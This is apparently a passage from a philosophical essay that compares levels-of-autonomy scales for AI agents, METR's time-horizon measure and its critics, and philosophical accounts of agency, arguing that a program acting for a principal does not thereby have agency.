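As the level of autonomy rises, users give less input and developers write less of the code, so people give up more control. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks also increase. At a low level, an inaccurate model may pick the wrong tool, while in a multi-step agent one error can lead to another. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents and that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They use "autonomy" rather than "agency" because philosophers usually explain agency in terms of mental states, which AI systems are not known to have.

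The top level is hard to apply because the paper describes it in two ways. By the scale's wording, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are fully autonomous, since they write and run new code, even if a programmer approves every command. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed-off copy of a project. The choice of definition determines whether they are condemning a popular kind of product or something much rarer.

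Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade systems by the role left to the user, who can be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch the agent and, if necessary, stop it. If the bookkeeper switches off the requests for approval, she moves from approver to observer, but the agent stays at the same level on the scale of Mitchell and colleagues because the model still determines the same things. The paper accordingly treats autonomy as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is.

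Hassan and colleagues modelled their levels on the best-known scale of this kind, the engineering standard SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a car drives itself under certain conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such driver within a limited area or in certain weather, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. Hassan and colleagues call these levels of "car autonomy", but J3016 advises against calling vehicles autonomous.

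The standard gives several reasons for avoiding the word "autonomous". Roboticists had used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people gradually stretched it until it meant little more than "automated". The word also obscures whether a car relies on outside help, such as data from other vehicles or a control centre. And in law, autonomy means self-governance, whereas even a driving system at Level 5, the highest level, follows its algorithms and its users' commands, including the destination a passenger enters.

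The same reasons apply to the invoice agent. It probably depends on a model that runs on another company's servers, and it works on October's invoices because the bookkeeper told it to. (Moral philosophers use "autonomy" for something more demanding still.)

### METR's time horizon

These scales describe how a system is set up but give little information about how much it can do. The most widely cited measure of how much a system can do is the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a given level of reliability, with length measured as the time a human expert needs.

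METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. METR then runs a model in a loop with tools six times on each task and has people check suspicious runs, in case the agent got a good score without doing the work. It then fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent probability of success.

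One can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If t equals h, P is one half. Put another way, the odds of success are (h / t)^b.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If h = 27 hours and, for illustration, b = 1, the agent's odds of success are three to one (75 percent) on a 9-hour task and one to three (25 percent) on an 81-hour task. If b were 2, the success rates would be 90 and 10 percent with the same horizon. The agent would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks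 of up to 6.75 hours if b is 1, or 13.5 hours if b is 2.

The 27-hour figure measures how difficult a task is by how long it would take a person. METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. METR also treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the invoice script, which does the same simple comparison every month, would not gain a longer horizon by running for another ten years.

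A 50 percent success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kind of task she has can predict the result much better than she could from its length alone.

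The figure of 27 hours depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR had warned earlier in 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had, and the November update added much longer ones. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed.

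The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is much better established than the horizon at any given time.

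Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind the curve, that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that this holds fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

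### From test tasks to delegated work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Invoice reconciliation only partly fits this description. A computer can check whether the totals agree, but not whether the bookkeeper should chase a supplier over £20 when the company depends on that supplier's goodwill. METR also likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since somebody who already knows the project would usually be faster.

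The November update included some tasks that call for more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. On designing tests, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

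Results from inside companies support the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. With a horizon of 27 hours and b = 1, the formula would predict about 90 percent for a three-hour task. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. But the OpenAI figure is closer to autonomy of execution as users would understand it, because it reflects how often somebody had to step in. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

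In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He concludes that the charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. But METR says that its horizons don't carry over to all kinds of work, so a large gap doesn't refute its measurements. Naam's critics have also objected that some of the jobs employees hand to an agent may be impossible for anybody. His figures are a better argument against forecasters who read the horizon as a measure of how much of a job an agent can take over.

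Even a perfect measure of this kind would mostly concern the choice of steps. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, however long the tasks they delegate. In METR's tests, people also choose the tasks, write the instructions and set the limits at which a run must end. A model that could set its own goals would have no occasion to do so in these tests, and its time horizon would be the same as if it could not.

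## What philosophers mean by agency

Time horizons and levels of autonomy describe how much a program can do without help, which is rarely what philosophers mean by agency. But philosophers sometimes use the word very loosely. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their Actions* (1998), start by describing an agent as something or someone that makes things happen. By this standard, beavers are agents when they build dams, and so is oxygen when it rusts iron. Cleaning products, thermostats that turn on the heating, and programs that print payslips are agents too.

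Most philosophers want a narrower notion of agency, because almost everything causes some change. Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), points out that broader descriptions also cover the sun when it burns somebody's skin and the vinegar that curdles milk for paneer. He wants the word "agency" to separate what somebody does from what merely happens, since people deal with the two differently. A woman who sees a ball flying at her only has to step aside. If a dog is chasing her, she has to expect it to turn and follow, and if a man is chasing her, she can also demand to know why.

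The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* draws similar distinctions. Fire acts on a log only in the sense of affecting it, whereas a cat stalking a bird acts in a way that fire does not. According to a tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle, a person knitting a sweater acts in a third way, because she is exercising her ability to reason. Philosophers who accept these distinctions can still disagree about where agency begins.

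### Intentional under some description

Recent philosophical accounts of agency usually start with intentional action. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it is a request for the person's reason. The question does not apply to a man who knocks a cup off a table because something startled him. He can say what caused the movement, but he had no reason for making it. It also does not apply if someone answers that he did not know he was doing it. It does apply if a person answers "For no particular reason", since he accepts that he might have had one.

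In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. He does this to work a pump, he pumps to refill a house's water supply, and he refills it because the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer to the question "Why?" redescribes what he is already doing and gives the intention behind the previous description. If the pump handle squeaks and he hasn't noticed, he is making it squeak, but not intentionally.

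She then changes the story so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. That is not a reason for poisoning anybody, so by her test he does not poison them intentionally, although she goes on to ask whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. He still pumps intentionally, because his reason for pumping is that it is his job.

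In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, the American philosopher Donald Davidson used this idea to say what an action is. In his example, a man who has just come home flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch intentionally, because he wanted the light on. He did not alert the burglar intentionally, but that is still his action because it is the same event as flipping the switch. In general, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description.

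The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception, together with the claim that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. A being then has agency if it can act intentionally. (Alvin Goldman counted four actions in the burglar case, but most philosophers now think that little else depends on the number.)

Davidson tested the idea on three cases in which a man spills his coffee. In the first, he spills it on purpose. In the second, he tips out his cup believing that it contains tea, and spilling the coffee is still his action because he meant to spill whatever was in the cup. In the third, someone else jogs his hand, and the spilling is not his action because he does nothing intentionally that could count as the spilling. "He spilled the coffee" is true in all three cases, so Davidson concluded that there is no "simple grammatical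 litmus of agency". The same applies to a sentence such as "the filter deleted my message". Under the standard conception, the filter acted only if it did something intentionally.

### What makes an action intentional?

The most widely held view is that behavior counts as action when the right mental states cause it. In Davidson's early version, these are a belief and what he called a "pro attitude", which can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but this isn't why he goes. Either desire would make the trip sensible. Davidson argued that the desire for a haircut explains the trip because only that desire, with the belief that goes with it, caused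 Larry to go.

Opponents of causal theories have to explain the difference another way. Some say that Larry would have gone even if he hadn't wanted a soda, but would have stayed at home if he hadn't needed a haircut. They think such facts show what his purpose was, and deny that these facts rest on causal relations between his mental states and his movements. Others hold that the person herself, not her desires and beliefs, causes the action. Critics reply that this doesn't explain how she controls what she does. Anscombe did not accept a causal theory either. She emphasised that people can say what they are intentionally doing without having to look.

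Later causal theorists added intentions to beliefs and desires. A man may want clean teeth and believe he must visit the dentist to get them, yet do nothing for months. According to Michael Bratman, whose work on intentions inspired the BDI systems of the 1990s, the man will set off only once he intends to go. In what philosophers call the standard theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement "in the right way".

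It is hard to say how a desire and a belief must cause a movement for it to count as an intentional action. Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would have made letting go reasonable from his point of view, and they caused his hold to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally and probably did not act at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Adding an intention does not remove the problem, because he might form the intention to let go and be so unnerved by it that his grip loosens.

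One proposed repair is to require that the intention cause the movement directly, without an attack of nerves in between. Another is to require that the movement be sensitive to the circumstances. If the rope were sticky, a climber letting go on purpose would open his hands wider, but the unnerved climber would not. Harry Frankfurt argued that the person must guide the movement while it happens, and that it is a mistake to look only at what comes before an action. Davidson himself despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action.

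The unnerved climber does seem to lack sensitivity and guidance, but these are not enough for agency on their own. A thermostat keeps the heating on for longer if somebody opens a window, so its behaviour is sensitive to circumstances in much the same way. According to the standard theory, it would also need beliefs, desires and intentions to be an agent.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Davidson thought it takes language, which would exclude cats and dogs. Others credit animals with beliefs and desires if that best explains how they behave. For those who follow Dennett's intentional stance, it is enough that attributing beliefs and desires to something successfully predicts its behavior, while most defenders of the standard theory require internal states that represent the world and the agent's goals. Two people who accept the standard theory can therefore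 disagree about whether a dog is an agent.

### Caring about one's own desires

Frankfurt also thought that persons differ from other agents in how they relate to their own desires. Pomona College's notes on his 1971 article explain this with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and takes it against his own wishes. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, also wants the drug but never considers whether he wants that desire to move him.

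The unwilling addict has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire about which of his desires should lead him to act. This is more than a desire to have a desire. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* mentions someone who wants to feel the desire for a drug, perhaps out of curiosity about what addicts go through, without wanting to take it. Wantons have no second-order volitions, and Frankfurt counts all non-human animals, young children and some adults among them.

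A wanton can still reason about how to get what he wants. The wanton addict might save money, find a dealer and take a bus across town, all intentionally and for a reason, so he is an agent according to the standard theory. But Frankfurt thinks he lacks something essential to being a person.

A desire about other desires is still one more desire that a person happens to have, so it isn't obvious why it should represent what she really wants. Bratman gives this role to what he calls self-governing policies. Suppose a woman often feels like getting even with her former business partner, but has a settled policy of not counting this as a reason for anything she does. According to Bratman, the policy has the "authority to speak for" her because it determines which desires she treats as reasons, and because keeping to it over the years helps make her life a single, continuing one. Full agency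 of this kind requires plans that extend well into the future.

David Velleman had made the stronger complaint in 1992 that the standard theory leaves the agent out. A person can disown any ordinary desire, even one that is making her act, and Velleman doubted that she takes part in such an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replies that the agent is simply the human being who acts. Someone who acts on a desire she disowns does take part, though in a defective way.

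Mele's reply seems right, because an unwilling addict who crosses town to buy drugs is still doing something. So it is better to read Frankfurt and Bratman as describing richer forms of agency than as saying what any agent must have. Someone who says that an animal or a program lacks agency may mean only that it lacks one of these richer forms.

### Agency without beliefs

A bacterium can swim towards food, although few people would say it has beliefs about where the food is. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), argue that it is still an agent. They thought that most of the AI definitions they reviewed, which included those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser, relied on words such as "action" and "goal" that themselves needed explaining. Their own account, minimal agency, has three conditions.

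An agent must make itself a distinct individual. A living cell does this by constantly rebuilding itself and the membrane around it. The parts of a clock hold together too, but what counts as part of the clock depends on the people who use it to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, something would have to distinguish the observer as well, and so on without end.

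It must also be the source of its activity. One might try to define this by asking where the energy comes from, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still seems to be acting. Comparing movements does not help much either, because a woman diving off a cliff falls in almost the same way as one who has slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the conditions of the interaction. Slightly simplified, they write:

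dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and p is some of the conditions under which the two interact. The equations for dS/dt and dE/dt are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both. The equation for Δp breaks the symmetry, because for some period the agent's own state changes p. For the diver, p includes the solid ground under her feet. She removes it by jumping, and gravity then pulls her down.

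Finally, the activity must be able to meet or fail to meet a norm that comes from the agent. A bacterium that swims away from its food fails by such a norm, because it will fall apart if it doesn't eat, whether or not anyone observes it. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues give two examples that each meet only two of the three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors follow no norm of hers, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need for warmth is met, but by the cat's activity rather than its own. A bacterium that swims towards its food by changing how its tail-like flagella rotate meets all three conditions.

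A thermostat clearly fails their criteria, though it is not one of their examples. It doesn't build or repair itself, and its survival doesn't depend on whether the room is warm. Somebody else chose the temperature, and Barandiaran and colleagues, unlike Franklin and Graesser, say that systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside are not models of agency.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that a set of processes that keep one another going, such as habits, might also qualify. They thought that artificial agents were still a long way off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their account of minimal agency more strictly, as requiring metabolism and therefore excluding artificial systems. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still treats agency as a matter of how a system organises itself, and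 applies the idea to everything from protocells to humans.

Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person building a model often decides what counts as changing the conditions and what counts as ordinary interaction. This is awkward because they wanted to identify agents without relying on an observer's choices. Ferrero raises a broader worry that accounts based on self-maintenance may too readily count simple organisms as agents and too readily exclude everything else. They might exclude a robot without a metabolism, or an immortal being, which would not need to keep itself alive.

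The account conflicts with the standard theory only if somebody claims that the standard theory covers all agency. If the standard theory describes only one important kind, bacteria can have a simpler kind. Some philosophers go much further and want to explain even human action without mental representations. This is fairly plausible for a jazz musician in the middle of a solo, but it is hard to see how it could work for someone planning next year's tour.

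### Praise and blame

Moral agency means being an appropriate subject of praise and blame, which requires more than the ability to act. Ferrero says that a dog chasing somebody may have reasons, but it does not understand them as reasons, so it makes no sense to ask the dog to justify itself or to hold it accountable. But people expect other people to justify what they did, unless they have an excuse or are too young or too ill to answer for it.

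People can also deserve blame for something they did not do intentionally. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of someone who throws a baseball and breaks a window. To decide whether he is responsible, we need to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that he might break it. Most people would blame the man who knew that he was pumping poison, even if they agreed with Anscombe that he did not poison anyone intentionally.

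Being a moral agent is also different from being owed moral consideration. Nobody blames a newborn for anything, but neglecting one would be wrong.

### Which account?

| Account | What it requires | Adult human | Bacterium | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest sense | Making something happen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal agency | Being a distinct individual and the source of its activity, with a norm of its own | Yes | Yes | No |
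| Standard conception and theory | Acting intentionally, through beliefs, desires and intentions that cause behaviour in the right way | Yes | No, on most views of belief | No, on most views of belief |
| Frankfurt on persons | Caring which of one's desires prevail | Usually | No | No |
| Bratman on self-governance | Long-term plans, and policies about which desires count as reasons | Usually | No | No |
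| Moral agency | Fitness for praise and blame | Usually | No | No |

*The thermostat verdicts apply each account's conditions; the sources do not all discuss thermostats.*

Some philosophers think most of these accounts describe different kinds of agency, while others think only one describes the real thing. Ferrero deliberately doesn't define agency in his introduction to the handbook, and none of its 42 chapters is called "What is agency?" Saying that something "has agency" is therefore not very informative unless the speaker also says which account they are using. A biologist who says bacteria have agency and a philosopher who denies it may agree about everything bacteria do.

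## Why acting for someone does not establish agency

A lawyer who acts for a client has agency by almost any account, so it is tempting to think that whatever acts for a client has it too. Franklin and Graesser gave the best short statement of this view in their reason for setting aside the delegate sense of "agent", which was that one who acts in place of another also acts. That remark suggests a longer argument:

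1. The program acts for a principal.
2. Whatever acts for another acts.
3. Whatever acts has agency.

The conclusion of this argument is that the program has agency. If the argument is sound, nobody has to study a mail program to find out whether it is an agent in the actor sense, because handling somebody's mail is enough to make it one.

The argument is valid as long as "acts" means the same thing throughout. Premise 2 looks like a truism because dropping "for" and what follows it usually keeps a sentence true, as when someone who cooks for her neighbours cooks. But the letter *x* in algebra stands for a number without standing. Whether "acts for" is more like "cooks for" or "stands for" depends on what "acts" means.

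### What a mail program does

Suppose a woman's email to her brother reaches a message transfer agent at nine o'clock, but the next machine on the route has lost power. The program stores the message, tries again at half past nine and passes it on to that machine.

If acting means causing a change, the program acts, because the message ends up on a different machine. It also acts for her, since she asked for the change. But by premise 3, everything that has effects would then have agency, including the power cut. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes sceptics who treat talk of AI doing things like talk of volcanoes destroying villages and detergent cleaning stains. The premise can still be true if "agency" is used in the broadest sense, in which oxygen has it when it rusts iron. The conclusion is then true, but it means only that the mail program has effects.

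Performing a function is more than causing a change, because something with a function can malfunction. The program would have malfunctioned if it had lost the message, whereas a power cut can't malfunction. But many things perform functions without acting. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives the example of a tree, which grows leaves although growing them is not an act. So premise 3 fails on this reading as well.

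If acting means acting intentionally, premise 3 holds, because the standard conception defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally. Premise 2 holds too. But premise 1 now means that the program intentionally relays the message for her, which nobody who doubts that the program has agency would grant. If we ask Anscombe's question "Why?" about the half-hour delay, the answer is that the other machine was down and an administrator had set the program to retry every thirty minutes. The administrator presumably had a reason for choosing that interval, but the argument needed to prove that the program had a reason of its own.

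Wong separates the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action or something that merely happens to it. The second question only makes sense once we know that the system can act. Philosophers have mostly been able to skip the first question because they were discussing healthy adults, whose ability to act was hardly in doubt. Anyone who starts from the claim that a mail program intentionally relays messages also skips the first question, but a mail program's ability to act can't be taken for granted.

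The argument is most persuasive when "acts" changes meaning partway through. In premise 1, "acts for" has its delegate sense, so the premise means only that the program does a job for the woman with her permission, which is true. In premise 3, "acts" means "acts intentionally". To connect the two, premise 2 must mean that whatever does a delegate's job acts intentionally, which is no longer a truism.

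| Meaning of "acts" | 1. The program acts for a principal | 2. Whatever acts for another acts | 3. Whatever acts has agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a change | True | True | False, except in the broadest sense of "agency" |
| Performs a function | True | True | False |
| Acts intentionally | The point in dispute | True | True |
| Does a delegate's job in "acts for", acts intentionally elsewhere | True | Unsupported | True |

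Lawyers and secretaries act intentionally when they act for someone, but relaying mail doesn't seem to require intention. Suppose the company that runs a mail transfer agent goes bankrupt and its customers leave, but nobody turns off the machine. The program keeps passing junk mail between abandoned accounts, waiting and retrying exactly as before, though it no longer has a principal. If being a delegate had given it agency, it would have lost that agency along with its principal, even though nothing inside it had changed.

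A recent exchange comes close to repeating Franklin and Graesser's step. The information-systems researcher Pär Ågerfalk describes digital agency as machines' ability to act for people and their institutions without supervision. Wong takes this to mean that machines' agency is parasitic on ours, and replies that even parasitic agency would mean that artificial agents can act. That doesn't seem to follow. When someone writes a letter with a pen, the pen's contribution depends entirely on her agency, and we don't conclude that the pen can write letters. Perhaps parasitic agency is like this, and people do all the acting by means of the program. Wong is right, though, that we then have to ask directly whether such systems can act.

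### The traffic light and the traffic officer

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), distinguish three things people may mean when they say an artefact has agency. The first is causal efficacy, where the artefact helps to bring something about, though never alone. Johnson's refrigerator keeps her food cold only because she plugs it in and pays the bill, and because the power company's employees go to work. The second is acting for, where the artefact performs a task on somebody's behalf. The third is autonomy, the ability to think, decide and intend, and to act accordingly. Johnson and Noorman are willing to say that artefacts have agency in the first two senses, but they warn that problems arise when people confuse these senses with one another.

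Johnson and Noorman take an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a traffic light replaces a police officer who stood in the road and gave hand signals. Engineers and regulators have delegated the officer's task to the light and built their intentions about who should stop and when into its design. Johnson and Noorman think the light acts for these people only metaphorically. It is *as if* the light worked for them, just as it is as if income tax software were one's accountant. They consider such metaphors useful to designers but also dangerous, because people may overestimate how much the two things have in common.

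It is probably better to treat the delegation as literal and only the *acting* as a possible metaphor. The traffic light has taken over the officer's job, and drivers do have to stop when it is red. A transfer agent does hold the woman's message, with the permission of whoever runs the mail service. If "acts for" were only a metaphor, the argument for the program's agency would fail, since a metaphor doesn't support a literal conclusion, but that reading seems to underrate what the light does.

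According to Johnson and Noorman, the main difference between delegating a task to a person and delegating it to an artefact is that only the person becomes responsible for it. If a clock's hands run backwards, we say it is broken and blame whoever made it, but a traffic officer who waved two lines of cars into each other would have to explain herself. Johnson and Noorman also describe a literary agent who negotiates a book contract. Her client can't specify every move in advance, so she does what she thinks appropriate, and they can revise their aims as they go. Artefacts, they say, follow well-defined rules and vary only in ways that people don't care about, such as a few milliseconds on a clock.

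This last contrast no longer holds up well. A language-model agent that reconciles invoices may handle two similar payments quite differently, and the bookkeeper may care a great deal about the difference. The contrast in responsibility has held up better, but it doesn't rule out that a traffic light has some simpler kind of agency. We don't hold dogs responsible for what they do either, and many philosophers think dogs act. The example does show that two things can do the same job for the same principal and differ enormously in their abilities.

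Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* discusses the same three conceptions and adds a stock market example. An investor used to phone a stockbroker, who looked for someone to trade with. Now she can enter the order on a website, and computers maintain the order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that clerks once kept by hand. Suppose she wants 200 shares in an airline at no more than £5 each. A program can match her order to a seller's by comparing two numbers. The broker could have done that too, but he might also have remembered that she had decided to stop buying airline shares, and called her back to ask whether she was sure. If she was, she would have ended up with the same 200 shares.

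Following Johnson and her co-author Keith Miller, Tollon explains why we can learn so little from the matching result. Scientists test a model of a physical system by checking whether it represents what actually happens. The designers of a trading program don't need it to represent how a broker thinks. They want it to make as much profit as possible within certain limits, and often the main aim is to outperform a person. The program can therefore take over the broker's function without having anything like the broker's reasons.

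### Two ways to misuse "autonomous"

Johnson and Noorman foresaw the problem with trying to repair the argument by adding that the program acts for its principal *autonomously*. In engineering, a system is autonomous if it operates without immediate human control, which is roughly what autonomy of execution means. In moral philosophy, on their account, a being is autonomous if it can freely choose what to do and act for reasons, and this is the basis for giving it rights and holding it responsible. A transfer agent is autonomous in the engineering sense, so if the conclusion uses the moral sense, the meaning has shifted again.

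Tollon thinks that the word "autonomous" causes trouble in both senses. The engineering sense relies on a division between a "getting ready" stage, when people prepare the system, and a "running" stage, when it works without them. Drawing on the computer scientist Richard Alterman, he objects that real systems alternate between the two. When a running system hits an error, its developers return it to the first stage to fix the bug, then run it again. Whatever intelligence it has comes from both stages, so much of the credit belongs to the people. Tollon concludes that one shouldn't call AI systems autonomous when discussing their design, although the word may be acceptable for describing their behavior.

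He is right that a transfer agent that runs smoothly for a year depends heavily on the administrator who configured and patched it. But people can repair a system between runs without directing it during a run, just as a night nurse can get her instructions every evening and still work through the night without supervision.

Tollon's criticism of the moral sense is stronger. According to him, Johnson rests it on something "mysterious" and non-deterministic in human decisions, which makes people free and therefore responsible. This assumes that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Many philosophers reject this position. Anyone who used it to decide which programs are agents would first have to settle whether human beings have free will. Tollon mentions less demanding notions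 of autonomy, such as acting in accordance with one's own aims or without coercion or manipulation.

He also objects to treating autonomy as proof of responsibility. In his example, somebody programs a military drone with a target's location. The drone flies there and strikes without further instructions, but the people at that location turn out to be civilians. Although the drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, a human made the mistake, and we would not hold the drone morally responsible.

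### Whose goals are they?

Some philosophers go further and treat a program's service to people as a reason to deny it full agency. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of software that monitors a user's mental health. It uses machine learning to pick up warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and if the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to seek help. It errs in that direction because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, not because of anything in its workings. The software can set itself smaller goals, but the overall goal is the designers'. Popa grants it minimal agency but not the more advanced kind, in which an agent pursues its own goals.

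One objection is that people didn't choose their most basic goals either. We evolved to want food and company, and our upbringing accounts for much of the rest. Popa replies that an animal's goals come from the interaction of nature and nurture, whereas a program's come from designers trying to solve a problem of their own. This difference is real in the case of evolution, which has no purposes.

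Upbringing is different, because parents do have purposes. A baker might have a daughter partly so that somebody will take over the bakery, and bring her up to love the trade. At thirty, she gets up at three every morning because she wants the bread to be good. She has this goal because her father planned it, but it is now her own, and she is acting on it. So a goal can originate in someone else's plan without still belonging to that person.

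The role the goal plays now seems to matter more. The baker's daughter can weigh baking bread against other things she wants, such as sleep, and she could sell the bakery. Human delegates are often less attached to the goals they serve. A lawyer who sues a client's neighbour over a hedge may not care about the hedge. She pursues her client's goal for her own reasons, such as her fee or her reputation. It is hard to find anything comparable in a mail transfer program, which is a good reason to doubt that it has agency. But both the lawyer and the program serve someone else's goal, so we have to examine each of them to find this difference.

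Popa's position also has an internal difficulty. She takes minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, and summarises their condition about norms as acting according to a certain goal or norm. But they require the norm to come from the agent itself, so if all the goals of the monitoring software belong to its designers, the software doesn't have minimal agency by their definition either.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives a related reason for denying that current AI systems have genuine agency, which is that they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". But objectives can be rigid without being borrowed from someone else, since a bacterium's objectives are about as rigid as any could be and are still its own.

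### Agency at a chosen level of description

A defender of the argument might respond by requiring less of an agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend a notion of agency, and even of moral agency, that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. They call the result "mind-less morality". On their view, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features someone chooses to consider. For example, an owner's description of a car might cover the alarm and the garage, while a mechanic's covers the engine. At a given level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes.

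In his own chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek volume, Floridi applies the conditions to Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the AI researcher Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Every box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal move. To choose a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads taken during the game. After a draw, the operator doubles the number of each of these beads, and after a win quadruples it. Eventually the losing moves disappear from the boxes, and Menace stops losing.

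Someone watching a single game can't see any learning, so at that level Menace is not an agent. Someone watching a long tournament sees that its way of choosing moves changes, so at that level it is one. But someone who opens the boxes and reads the operator's instructions sees that the rule stays the same and only the number of beads changes, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

Even if we used "agency" in this undemanding sense, we couldn't infer that something is an agent from the fact that it acts for someone. None of the three conditions involves a principal, and Menace can meet them all without acting for anybody. An ordinary transfer agent may serve thousands of people. It interacts with other machines, and it changes state when its retry timer runs out. But if we describe it at a level that includes the retry rule, it never changes that rule, so it isn't an agent in this sense.

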